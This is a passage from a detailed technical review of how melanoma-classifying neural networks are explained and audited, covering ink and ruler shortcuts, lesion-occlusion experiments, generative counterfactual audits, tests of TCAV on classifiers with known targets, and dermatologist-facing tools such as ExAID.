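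An unchanged logit is harder to interpret than a changed one. Suppose a network's melanoma logit is 4 · max(veil, ink) − 2, where veil and ink are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. A photograph with both has a logit of 2, or a probability of 88%. Erasing either one alone leaves the logit at 2, but erasing both lowers it to −2, or 12%. Someone who tried one edit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither feature.

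### Ink on the skin

Ink is a real shortcut. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested its effect on a certified melanoma classifier. They compared three sets of dermoscopic images of the same 130 lesions (107 naevi and 23 melanomas): one without markings, one with violet ink from a surgical skin marker, and one cropped to remove the ink.

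| Images | Naevi classified as melanoma | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 95.7% |
| Marked | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 100% |
| Cropped | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 100% |

With ink markings, the classifier misdiagnosed 41 more of the same naevi as melanoma. The ink didn't determine the diagnosis by itself, since the classifier still labelled 49 of the marked naevi benign. The increase in sensitivity isn't an improvement, because it reflects only one more detected melanoma and came from a feature unrelated to the disease.

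The comparison between unmarked and marked images is better evidence about ink than the results on cropped images. If cropping had removed only the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it rose to 97%. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and either change could have raised specificity.

A heatmap could show this shortcut because the ink does not overlap any clinical feature. Winkler and colleagues' own gradient heatmaps highlighted the markings.

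The same shortcut appeared in large multimodal models, which process text as well as images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined concept vectors linked to predictions of malignancy. The images with the highest and lowest activations showed that two of these vectors represented blue or purple skin markings, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The researchers then drew purple and blue dots on generated images of plain skin. This confirmed that the models used the markings themselves as a sign of malignancy, since the images contained no lesions.

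Rulers can become a shortcut in much the same way. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions. It also lists dark corners and the tone of the surrounding skin as likely shortcuts. Its method edits the surrounding skin but not the lesion, to make classifiers less dependent on the background. A heatmap could mark a ruler or a dark corner, but heat on the surrounding skin wouldn't show that the classifier was using skin tone.

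### Removing the lesion step by step

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the lesion itself. They used 2,594 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They prepared four versions of each image, all 299 pixels wide and high:

1. The complete image.
2. The image with every pixel inside the lesion painted black. The dermoscopic structures are gone, but the silhouette still shows the border.
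3. The image with a black rectangle over the whole lesion. This hides the shape of the border, but the size of the rectangle still reflects the size of the lesion.
4. The image with a black square of at least 250 by 250 pixels centred on the lesion. It covers about 70% of the image and is meant to hide the lesion's size as well.

The researchers trained an Inception v4 network on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way. The AUC fell as they removed more information, but even with the large square it stayed above 67%, the AUC of 157 German dermatologists who assessed 100 complete dermoscopic images in another study. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained a network on ISIC and tested it on the Atlas. Networks that received only black images had an AUC of 50%, as expected from guessing.

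The comparison with dermatologists overstates the problem because they assessed different images. The Atlas contains many textbook cases. Scores on the 7-point checklist, taken from the Atlas's own labels, reach an AUC of 91.7%, so 67% is a low standard for that collection. The 50% from black images is a better baseline. The result is still striking by that comparison, because a narrow frame of skin around a black square contained enough information to separate many melanomas from benign lesions.

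Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to bias in the datasets, such as artefacts from the way clinics took the photographs, but they didn't identify the artefacts responsible. Some information about the lesion may also have survived. If a lesion's rectangle was larger than the standard square, they kept it at its original size, so the largest lesions still had the largest boxes. They centred each square on its lesion, so an off-centre square also showed where the lesion had been. The remaining skin may also be medically informative, since it can reflect the patient's age, sun exposure or the part of the body. Bissoto and colleagues think this skin is unlikely to contain useful medical information because the diagnostic algorithms don't use it, but those algorithms don't include everything associated with melanoma.

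The experiment shows what networks can learn from the datasets. It doesn't show that a network trained on complete images ignores the lesion, because a separate network was trained on each altered version. A network trained only on the frame has to use it, whereas one trained on complete images can use the lesion, the frame or both. The networks trained on complete images performed best overall. If they had used only the surrounding skin, they should have done no better than networks trained on the skin alone, so they probably used something in the lesion as well.

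The Atlas's difficult cases were an exception, because removing the lesion made little difference to the AUC. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the network relied on artefacts even in complete images. To test that directly, researchers would have to keep one trained network fixed and alter only the test images, for example by moving a melanoma onto the background of a naevus. A heatmap of the complete image could raise the same suspicion if it highlighted areas outside the lesion, but it couldn't show how much diagnostic information the background contains, because the network might not use all of it.

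*The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* reversed the procedure by keeping the lesion and painting everything else white, then trained a new Inception v3 network on the altered HAM10000 images. This network can't use a ruler in the background, but its accuracy is likewise no evidence about a network trained on complete images.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried adding clinical information by giving networks maps of five dermoscopic structures, including pigment network, globules and streaks. The networks received either the maps alone, only the original pixels inside the mapped structures, or the complete image with the maps as an extra channel. They performed no better with any of these inputs than with the complete image alone, and with the first two they performed worse than with images of healthy skin without the lesion.

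They suggest that the dataset may have destroyed useful correlations between the structures and the diagnosis. The maps may also have contributed to the result, because they record where a pigment network lies but not whether it is typical or atypical, and experts often disagree about the location. The extra channel might also have been redundant if the network could already detect the structures in the image.

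### Two versions of the same lesion

Black boxes are crude alterations, and many features have no part that a box could cover. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, instead trained networks to redraw photographs so that a classifier's prediction changed. They published the work in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They studied five classifiers:

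| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a prominent academic classifier | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier, of which a later version has European approval | Clinical only |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic only |

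Clinical images are taken with an ordinary camera, without a dermatoscope. DeGrave and colleagues ran every classifier on 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k. All the images showed melanomas or benign lesions that resemble them.

For each classifier and image type, they trained a separate generator, G. It takes a photograph x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's output (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and produces an altered photograph G(x, c). Training adjusts the generator towards three goals:

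- The result should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated photographs from real ones, and the generator learns to make this difficult.
- The classifier's output for the result should fall in the target range.
- The alteration should be reversible. If c is the range of the original photograph and c′ is the new target, then G(G(x, c′), c) should be close to x. This discourages changes that discard the identity of the lesion.

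In the earlier version of this technique, the discriminator compared a generated "malignant" image only with real images that the classifier had rated malignant. If those images often contained hair, the generator could have added hair to match them, even if hair did not affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the generated images with all the real images, which removed this source of irrelevant features.

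Two counterfactual images, one benign and one malignant, were generated from each original, and the classifier had to place them on opposite sides of its decision threshold. Comparing these two images with each other, rather than with the original, also helps keep the generator's own artifacts from looking like reasons for the diagnosis. For example, if the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both images are blurred, so the blur doesn't show up as a difference between them.

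Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then examined the pairs without knowing which classifier was involved or which image it had rated malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed. They first used their own words, and the researchers later turned common descriptions into a list that still allowed new ones. The final comparison used 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals for which all five classifiers had acceptable pairs, giving 960 pairs.

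### What changed between the versions

The table lists the main differences and their effect on the malignancy score. The last column is based on the limits of heatmaps described earlier. DeGrave and colleagues also expect heatmaps to miss most of the features they found.

| Feature | Effect on the malignancy score | Could a heatmap have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Raised it in all five classifiers, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | It could mark the lesion, but not darkness |
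| Atypical pigment network | Raised it in DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | A fine map could mark the lines, but not their irregularity |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually raised it, on both image types | No |
| Blue-whitish veil | Typically raised it, most prominently in SIIM-ISIC | It could mark the patch, but not name the feature |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Raised or lowered it, depending on the classifier | Yes, if the map was fine enough |
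| Hair | Usually lowered it on dermoscopic images, sometimes raised it on clinical ones | Yes, if the map was fine enough |
| Skin grooves around the lesion | Lowered it in Scanoma and ModelDerm | It could mark the skin, but not its texture |
| Darker surrounding skin | Raised it, most prominently in SIIM-ISIC | It could mark the skin, but not its tone |
| Pinker image | Raised or lowered it, depending on the classifier | No |

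The classifiers thus used several features that dermatologists use. Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The effect of an atypical pigment network on three of the classifiers is especially relevant to TCAV studies of dermoscopic images, because it was found by altering images rather than by using a direction in the activations.

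The same classifiers also used features with little or no support in the diagnostic literature. Scanoma misclassified one benign lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Skin grooves may indicate the patient's age or the part of the body, but deeper grooves don't make a mole safer. Scanoma made the same mistake with another benign lesion because of its atypical network and dark pigment, though the dermatologists would have biopsied that lesion too. In either case, a heatmap concentrated on the lesion might have looked reasonable.

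Darker surrounding skin has several possible explanations. Sometimes the generator darkened only the edge of the lesion, which made the lesion larger, and sometimes it deepened a shadow or darkened all the skin. The images can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting or camera settings. A dependence on skin tone would be a serious problem for patients with darker skin, and DeGrave and colleagues note that the SIIM-ISIC classifier was trained only on images of light skin.

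Agreement with dermatologists was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions. ModelDerm agreed with them less than expected by chance on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training. On those images, a darker lesion lowered its malignancy score, the opposite of what clinicians are taught. So finding a clinical feature in an explanation doesn't show that a classifier uses it as dermatologists do, because the feature can change the score in the wrong direction.

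The frequencies in this study don't measure how much each feature changed the classifier's score. A feature that the dermatologists noted in 60% of pairs, for example, wouldn't necessarily have three times the effect of one they noted in 20%. It might be easier to see, relevant to more lesions or easier for the generator to alter. A generator can darken a lesion without redrawing anything, but it has to change the whole outline to make a border irregular. If both changes would raise the score, the generated images might usually show a darker lesion. A feature that is rarely noted may therefore still affect the score.

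The pairs also changed several features at once. DeGrave and colleagues designed the training to discourage irrelevant changes, but a pair with darker pigment, less hair and a pinker background doesn't show how much each change affected the classifier's output. They wanted to confirm the findings by altering one feature at a time. They had no reliable way to do this for most features, such as an atypical pigment network, so they tested colour.

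### Testing colour directly

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of colour using images from a generator trained on ISIC 2020. They changed only the target for the image's average colour, while keeping the random starting pattern and all the concept settings the same. This changed the melanoma logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. The logit rose by 0.23 to 0.60 for every 10-point fall in lightness on a scale from 0 to 100. If the logit is the logarithm of the odds, as in a typical two-class network, each such fall multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by 1.3 to 1.8.

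The colour target applied to the whole image, so the result doesn't distinguish a darker lesion, which can matter for diagnosis, from a darker exposure, which doesn't. A heatmap wouldn't make this distinction either.

DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in a colour space that separates hue and saturation from lightness. The shift was visible but still plausible for a photograph. It left the lesion's outline and structures in place and was designed to leave lightness unchanged, so it comes close to the ideal of altering a single feature.

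Making images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, in line with the dermatologists' descriptions. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which runs from 0 to 1. If the threshold were 0.5, a fall that large would change a score of 0.60 from malignant to benign. A different lamp or camera setting could produce a similar tint. The tint covers the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular region to mark.

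This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance, but little evidence about whether they respond to uneven colour, the criterion dermatologists use, because the shift moved every colour in the same direction and largely preserved the differences between them. A better test would give every pixel the lesion's average hue and keep its original lightness. If this lowered the malignancy score more than an equally large tint did, the classifier would probably be responding to the variety of colours.

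Converting images to greyscale removes colour differences. *Transfer Learning for Melanoma Detection* (2017), an entry in that year's ISIC challenge, trained a small network from scratch on 128-pixel images with and without colour and found no difference in performance. It cautions that this network performed poorly, and it didn't repeat the comparison with its better networks for lack of time. The small network may have failed to learn from colour. Greyscale images also keep the contrast between dark and light pigment, so equal performance wouldn't show that pigmentation is unimportant.

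### Testing the border

The evidence on borders is weaker. In Bissoto and colleagues' experiment, the AUC fell when a black rectangle replaced the lesion's black silhouette. The silhouette already hid the structures inside the lesion, but the rectangle also hid the lesion's outline and the skin next to it, so one or both must have contained useful information. Bissoto and colleagues also trained a separate network on each version of the images, so the fall doesn't show that a network trained on complete images uses the border.

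DeGrave and colleagues list uneven borders among the distinctive features of only one classifier, ModelDerm, and only on clinical images. This doesn't rule out a role for borders in dermoscopic classifiers, because pigment may be easier for a generator to alter than an outline.

Smoothing the outline, as suggested earlier, is a better test of border irregularity than blurring the edge, if it preserves the lesion's area, its contrast with the skin and the structures near the edge. As a control, researchers could warp the outline by the same amount without making it smoother. Blurring is simpler, but it would confuse irregularity with sharpness, since a jagged border can be sharp or faint, and it would erase any streaks at the edge.

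If smoothing lowered the melanoma logit across many lesions and the control warp did not, that would be strong evidence that the classifier uses border irregularity.

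## Does TCAV identify the right concept when the answer is known?

A TCAV score for a melanoma classifier is hard to verify because nobody knows beforehand which features the classifier uses. To get around this, researchers train a known-target classifier, a network that detects one chosen concept, and check whether an explanation method ranks that concept above the others. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test using captions written on photographs. TCAV did well, but a caption looks nothing like a photographed object such as a cab. In a November 2026 preprint, Rahman and colleagues applied the idea to dermoscopic concepts, comparing two versions of TCAV with an audit that alters images and with a formula fitted to concept scores.

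### A generator with seven settings

The audit uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Rahman and colleagues trained it on 584 melanomas and 8,760 benign lesions from the ISIC 2020 collection. The model takes seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each criterion on the 7-point checklist. To test pigmentation, they generated series of images in which that setting rose from 0 to 1 while the noise, the colour target and the other six settings stayed fixed. The effect on a classifier is the average change in its logit between the first and last image of each series. They used four starting points, of which two were fixed profiles of a typical benign lesion and a rather extreme melanoma, and two used the concept scores of real images.

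ISIC 2020 has no concept labels, so a network, labeller A, produced them. It learned the seven criteria from Derm7pt's expert labels and then scored the ISIC images, and the generator learned its settings from those scores. Rahman and colleagues trained a separate network, labeller B, to assess the generated images, because labeller A's own mistakes would have gone unnoticed if it had done both jobs. On Derm7pt test images, the mean AUC for detecting the concepts was 0.82 for labeller A and 0.85 for labeller B.

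Four of the seven settings worked tolerably well by labeller B's scores: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures. Each raised the score for its own concept more than any other setting did. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a setting can meet it and still change several other concepts, as all four did.

### Why the first controls failed

To make the first known-target classifiers, Rahman and colleagues sorted the training images by labeller A's score for one concept and trained a network to separate the top quarter from the bottom quarter. They made one classifier for pigmentation and one for the blue-whitish veil. The audit failed the test they had set in advance.

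The classifiers were at fault. A veil is rare in ISIC 2020, and only 13 of the 584 melanomas had a veil score of 0.5 or more. Most of the roughly 1,130 images in the top quarter probably had no visible veil, only a score slightly above zero. The two groups differed more in vascular structures and pigment network than in the veil, so the classifiers learned those features instead. The audit identified those features, which counted as a wrong answer.

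TCAV passed the same test because its concept images shared the test's error. These veil images came from the top tenth of the same scores, so they had the same excess of vessels and pigment network. The "veil" CAV therefore pointed towards the features that the "veil" classifier had learned, and the two errors cancelled out. Other methods could pass tests of this kind for the same reason.

### Matched pairs

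For the second attempt, Rahman and colleagues paired images that differed in one concept and were alike in the other six. Each image with a high score for vascular structures, for example, got a partner with a low score, the same diagnosis and similar scores for everything else. "Similar" meant that the distance

d = √(Σ (a_j − b_j)²)

was at most 0.5, where a_j and b_j are the two images' scores for concept j in standard deviations. They allowed a distance of 1.0 for regression structures, which are rarer. A network trained on such pairs gains little from the other six concepts, though it may still use something that none of the seven scores measures, such as lesion size. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they know what these classifiers were trained to detect but not how they detect it.

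For each of the four concepts, they trained three ResNet-50 classifiers with different seeds (the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of training) and one vision transformer classifier. The audit passed if the target's setting had the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. Because labeller A had also supplied the generator's settings, they trained another set of classifiers using labeller B's scores for the pairing. This set left out regression structures because there were too few pairs.

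| Method | Pairs from labeller A | Pairs from labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Image-altering audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, Captum library | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Formula fitted to concept scores | 16 of 16 | – |

TCAV picked the right concept in 11 of 16 attempts, much better than the roughly two expected from guessing among seven concepts. It recovered 11 of the 12 ResNet targets but failed on all four vision transformers.

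The audit's four successes on regression structures were narrow. In at least one of the two starting points based on real images, the regression setting moved the logit about as much as the strongest other setting. The evidence for the audit is better for the three concepts that also passed with labeller B's pairs, and Rahman and colleagues claim validity only for those.

### Where TCAV went wrong

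Rahman and colleagues average each layer's activations over all positions in the image before computing a CAV, which might explain some of the trouble with vision transformers. A standard vision transformer takes its diagnosis from a single extra "class" token, alongside 196 tokens for patches of the image. At the last block, the logit's gradient therefore involves only the class token, while the CAV comes almost entirely from the patches. They don't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for failures at the middle block, which they also used.

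The concept images may also have caused some of the five failures. Rahman and colleagues matched the images that trained the classifiers but not the images that defined the CAVs. A CAV for vascular structures could therefore still partly encode pigmentation, as CAVs in ordinary use probably do. Computing the CAVs from matched pairs as well would show how many of the failures came from the concept images.

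Captum is a widely used open-source library of explanation methods, and its version of TCAV was run with default settings at the last layer only. 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, mostly because everything above that layer is linear in two of the three network designs. With ten runs per concept, a mean score of 0.9 or 1.0 therefore reflects how often the CAV pointed the same way, not how much the concept matters to the classifier, so ranking concepts by these scores is unlikely to identify the target. The researchers' version had the same problem at the last layer of the ResNets, but it also used a middle layer and broke ties by how closely each CAV aligned with the gradient. A plain TCAV score discards that alignment information, so the result of 11 of 16 may overstate how well the standard method works.

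Rahman and colleagues also found a fault in how Captum 0.9.0 reports a CAV's accuracy, which users are usually advised to check first. Captum reported an accuracy of 0.5 even for two sets of examples that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. The fault doesn't affect the CAVs or the scores, and the current code handles this case correctly.

### Retraining the classifier

TCAV's results also changed when Rahman and colleagues retrained a network with another seed. They built a profile of each classifier from the TCAV effects of all seven concepts in every configuration, then compared profiles by rank correlation. The mean correlation was 0.32 between classifiers of the same design with different seeds. It was only 0.07 between classifiers of different designs, so one's TCAV ranking was almost no help in predicting another's.

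Some of this variation may be real, because two networks trained on the same images can rely on different features. But the formula fitted to concept scores gave the most stable profiles, so the classifiers must have been more alike than TCAV suggested. When researchers apply TCAV to a single network, as Lucieri and colleagues did, it might well rank the concepts differently in a retrained copy.

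Collecting more random images would not necessarily make TCAV scores more stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* keeps the network fixed and varies only the random images used to compute the CAV. Using ten times as many random images reduces the CAV's variance tenfold, but in most of the paper's experiments the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell, probably because derivatives near zero kept changing sign.

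Wenkmann and Garreau advise dividing the random images among many runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that this makes every CAV noisier. They prefer to compute one CAV from all the images and combine it with their smooth votes. Under their assumptions, the result matches the average of many runs and has no more variance. Both papers study a network that has already been trained, so neither remedy reduces the variation between training seeds.

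### A formula that also got every answer right

Rahman and colleagues call the last method in the comparison observational attribution. They used 969 real test images to fit a linear formula that predicts a classifier's logit from labeller B's seven concept scores and the image's average colour. The concept with the largest coefficient is the answer. The method doesn't require altering images or examining the network's internals. It recovered all 16 targets, but it has no significance test.

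TCAV succeeded because these classifiers are unusually easy to explain. Matching had removed most of the benefit of learning anything other than the target concept, so the concept associated with a high logit was also the one that produced it. A melanoma classifier, by contrast, is trained on images in which the concepts occur together, and it can use several of them at once, along with features that nobody has scored.

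A formula that included the veil but not ink would attribute the ink-detecting network's output to the veil. Matched classifiers can't reveal this error, because matching removes the correlations that cause it.

The formula and the audit gave conflicting results on the real melanoma classifiers. Vascular structures had the largest coefficient in all six ISIC 2020 classifiers that Rahman and colleagues examined first, but raising the vascular setting moved the logit by only 0.29 on average. Raising the setting for regression structures increased the logit, even though their coefficient was negative in all six.

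### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Any network that responds to images will respond to some changes in them, even if it has learned nothing about melanoma. To measure how often this happens, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, so the networks could not learn what melanoma looks like. Even so, 13% of the tests on them gave a positive and significant effect. These effects were real responses, because the test measures only whether one network's logit moves consistently across generated lesions.

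Under the passing rule, 4 of the 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment network detector, so a single pass is weak evidence. But if a classifier that had learned nothing relevant passed for pigmentation 22% of the time, four such classifiers would all pass only about 0.2% of the time. The audit's full set of successes is therefore unlikely to be luck.

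A stricter measure subtracts the largest effect of any other setting from the target's effect, then divides the difference by the spread of the classifier's logits on real images. For pigment network and vascular structures, every matched classifier scored higher than all 18 shuffled-label classifiers. For pigmentation, seven of eight did. Rahman and colleagues chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new classifiers.

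The researchers ran TCAV on only one of the 18 shuffled-label classifiers, and it did poorly. The largest TCAV effect in that classifier was 83% as large as the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit the researchers had set beforehand. This is unsurprising because the TCAV score ignores the size of an effect.

### What moved the real melanoma classifiers

Raising the pigmentation setting from 0 to 1 increased the melanoma logit in all 21 classifiers of the main comparison, by a mean of 3.12 in the 15 networks trained on ISIC 2020 and 4.01 in the six trained on HAM10000. A rise of 3.12 multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. This change in pigmentation is much larger than the usual difference between two lesions, because three-quarters of the training images had a pigmentation score below 0.24.

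Most of the shuffled-label classifiers also responded more to pigmentation than to anything else, so the ranking alone means little. The size of the response is more informative. The mean effect, relative to the spread of each network's logits, was 1.01 in the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled-label ones. DeGrave and colleagues, who used a different kind of generator and had dermatologists read the images, had also found that darker pigmentation usually raised malignancy scores.

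We can be less certain that pigmentation itself was responsible, because changing its setting also changed the veil and other features. Rahman and colleagues estimated that, in the first six classifiers, the veil accounted for only 3–18% of the effect, while pigmentation contributed 0.38 to 1.38 logits and average colour about the same. In the 31 series where pigmentation rose more than any other concept, the logit still increased by about 2. But the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits, so features that labeller B doesn't score may have caused much of the effect.

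The same side effects may have hidden a response to vessels. The researchers estimate that the change in vascular structures added 0.40 to 1.25 logits, while the same setting also reduced other concepts, which subtracted 0.12 to 0.77. If so, the formula was partly right about vessels and the audit understated their effect. This result applies only to ISIC 2020, because the vascular setting lowered the logit in the HAM10000 classifiers.

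The finding for regression structures is the least secure. It did not transfer to the HAM10000 classifiers, where the effect was clearly positive in only one of the six. It also depends on labeller A alone, and nobody has explained why the formula gives regression structures the opposite sign.

Pigment network had a mean effect of only 0.05 in the first six classifiers, although an atypical network scores two points on the checklist and irregular pigmentation only one. The classifiers may still use it, because both labellers put the network on a single scale, with 0 for absent, 0.5 for typical and 1 for atypical. If a typical network lowers the melanoma logit and an atypical one raises it, absent and atypical networks can have the same logit even in a classifier that uses the network heavily. For the same reason, recovering "pigment network" as a target doesn't show that a method can tell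 an atypical network from a typical one.

Resolution may also matter. The generated images are 128 pixels wide, and the classifiers received real photographs reduced to the same size and then enlarged. A network line three pixels wide in a 224-pixel image is less than two pixels wide at 128. These classifiers may have relied on dark pigment partly because blurring had removed the finer structures, and a classifier trained on sharper images might behave differently.

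No dermatologist examined the generated images, so it is unclear whether raising the pigment network setting produces anything an expert would call atypical. Both labellers learned from the same Derm7pt images and may share errors. The real melanoma classifiers also separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.68, which suggests that the generated images lack much of what distinguishes real melanomas from real benign lesions. Rahman and colleagues wrote each rule into their code before the run that tested it, but they devised the matched design after the first design failed. The study is a preprint, and apparently no other group has repeated it.

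### Known answers outside dermoscopy

TCAV has made the same kinds of mistake in similar tests. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The researchers confirmed that the network had learned to ignore colour by recolouring each bar, which left the prediction unchanged. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. When the colours were balanced, it correctly found no influence. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a co-author of the paper.

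Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring a concept's effect by generating two images that differ only in that concept, and Rahman and colleagues' audit is based on this idea. Goyal and colleagues warned that a generator can learn the same correlations as a classifier and add cars to a street when it should add bicycles. The side effects of the pigmentation setting are an example of this problem.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, used microscope images of lymph nodes and raised the contrast of those that showed cancer, so that a classifier would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed each test image's contrast by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. The derivatives that TCAV computes for individual images had no detectable relation to these changes (a rank correlation of −0.09). Their own method takes a real step along the CAV and runs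 the rest of the network:

s(x) = h(f(x) + αv) − h(f(x))

Here h gives a class probability and α is the step length. The correlation rose to 0.85, so the CAV had captured contrast well enough and the problem was the derivative. However, TCAV was designed to describe whole classes, and this test was on single images.

Pfau and colleagues also tested concepts that seemed irrelevant to a class, such as colour for aprons and texture for sharks. All of them were significant under TCAV's t-test. The researchers then replaced the t-test with a test that compared each concept's CAVs with CAVs computed from the same images with shuffled labels. After correction for multiple tests, none of the concepts remained significant. However, they chose these pairs by intuition, and a network might use colour to recognise an apron.

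The cleanest known answers come from text, where people can change one thing at a time. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had people rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that a single aspect changed, such as the food or the service, and had other people check every edit. They compared the actual change in a classifier's output with the change that TCAV and several other methods predicted. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline that looked up another review with the desired combination of aspects and used the classifier's output for that review. A dermoscopic equivalent would need image pairs in which dermatologists had confirmed that only the veil, or only the pigment network, differed.

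## Do explanations help dermatologists judge a classifier's diagnosis?

An explanation may lead a dermatologist to trust a classifier more, diagnose more lesions correctly, or notice more of the classifier's mistakes. These effects don't always occur together. Suppose a classifier that chooses between melanoma and naevus is right about 80 of 100 lesions. Without explanations, a dermatologist agrees with 70 of its correct diagnoses and 12 of its wrong ones, so she gets 78 lesions right. With explanations, she agrees with 76 of the correct diagnoses and 16 of the wrong ones, so she gets 80 right. She is more accurate and probably trusts the classifier more, but she now catches only 4 of its 20 mistakes, compared with 8 before.

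### Concepts and locations in ExAID

A heatmap highlights part of an image without naming the feature there. A TCAV score measures the influence of a named concept across a whole class of images, but a dermatologist needs to know about one lesion, and the score doesn't show where the concept appears. *ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) combines text with visual maps to explain individual diagnoses. According to the survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), ExAID adds three modules to a classifier. The first uses CAVs to identify concepts in the image. The second produces concept localisation maps, which highlight where each concept appears. The third writes a short text that grades the evidence for each concept as absent, moderate or strong.

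Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) describe an early prototype in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*. It measured whether each of these concepts was present: typical and atypical pigment networks, streaks, regular and irregular dots and globules, and the blue-whitish veil. It then used a set of rules to turn the measurements into sentences.

Detecting a concept with a CAV doesn't show that the classifier used it. A lesion can have "strong evidence of a blue-whitish veil", and the map can locate the veil correctly, even if the classifier based its diagnosis on an ink mark. Combining concepts with a map makes the explanation easier to read than a plain heatmap, but it still has the weaknesses of the CAVs it uses.

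### What the co-design group asked

Zicari and colleagues brought together 35 experts, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and engineers, for three online workshops about the prototype. The assessment was not fully independent, because the group worked with ExAID's developers to improve the design, and Lucieri and three of his ExAID co-authors, Braun, Dengel and Ahmed, co-wrote the report.

The experts first asked whether the system was needed and whether clinicians and patients wanted it. The dermatologists in the group saw some value in explanations, because doctors who ask a colleague for a second opinion also expect reasons. But they doubted that the chosen concepts would mean the same to every user. Many dermatologists learn dermoscopy from weekend courses or books, and there are no uniformly accepted criteria. The dermatologists wanted recognised expert groups to agree on criteria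 first and then validate the tool. They also wanted someone to check whether criteria devised for human readers can simply be transferred to an AI device.

Other members questioned whether diagnosis was the right target. A dermatologist has to decide whether to remove a lesion, and doctors remove roughly 6 to 22 lesions for every melanoma they find. Some melanomas would never have harmed the patient. Zicari and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that this was true of 54% of melanomas diagnosed in women and 58% of those in men in 2012. An explanation could therefore help a doctor find more melanomas without benefiting patients.

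The workshops left several of these questions open. The developers had not decided whether the system was for dermatologists or for patients examining themselves, and nobody had run a clinical trial. The training images also did not include darker skin or some parts of the body, such as the nails, so the group advised against using the system on either.

### A network trained on dermatologists' criteria

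In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built dermatologists' diagnostic criteria into the classifier. They were concerned that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area of a heatmap will assume the network based its diagnosis on that feature, which the heatmap can't confirm.

The researchers compiled a list of ten melanoma criteria, such as grey patterns and thick branched lines, and eight naevus criteria, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists then labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and naevi from HAM10000. They knew each diagnosis and explained it by choosing criteria from the list and outlining them in the image. ExAID had only 1,023 lesions with concept labels because its labels came from PH2 and Derm7pt.

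The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to predict the criteria and to place its Grad-CAM heat inside the dermatologists' outlines. Training minimised the sum

L = L_C + 10 · L_A

L_C penalizes predicting the wrong criteria. L_A penalizes a mismatch between a criterion's Grad-CAM map and the criterion's outline, measured as 1 minus the Dice coefficient. For two regions with areas A and B, the Dice coefficient is 2 · (shared area) / (A + B), so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a lesion lacked a criterion, the target was a map with no heat.

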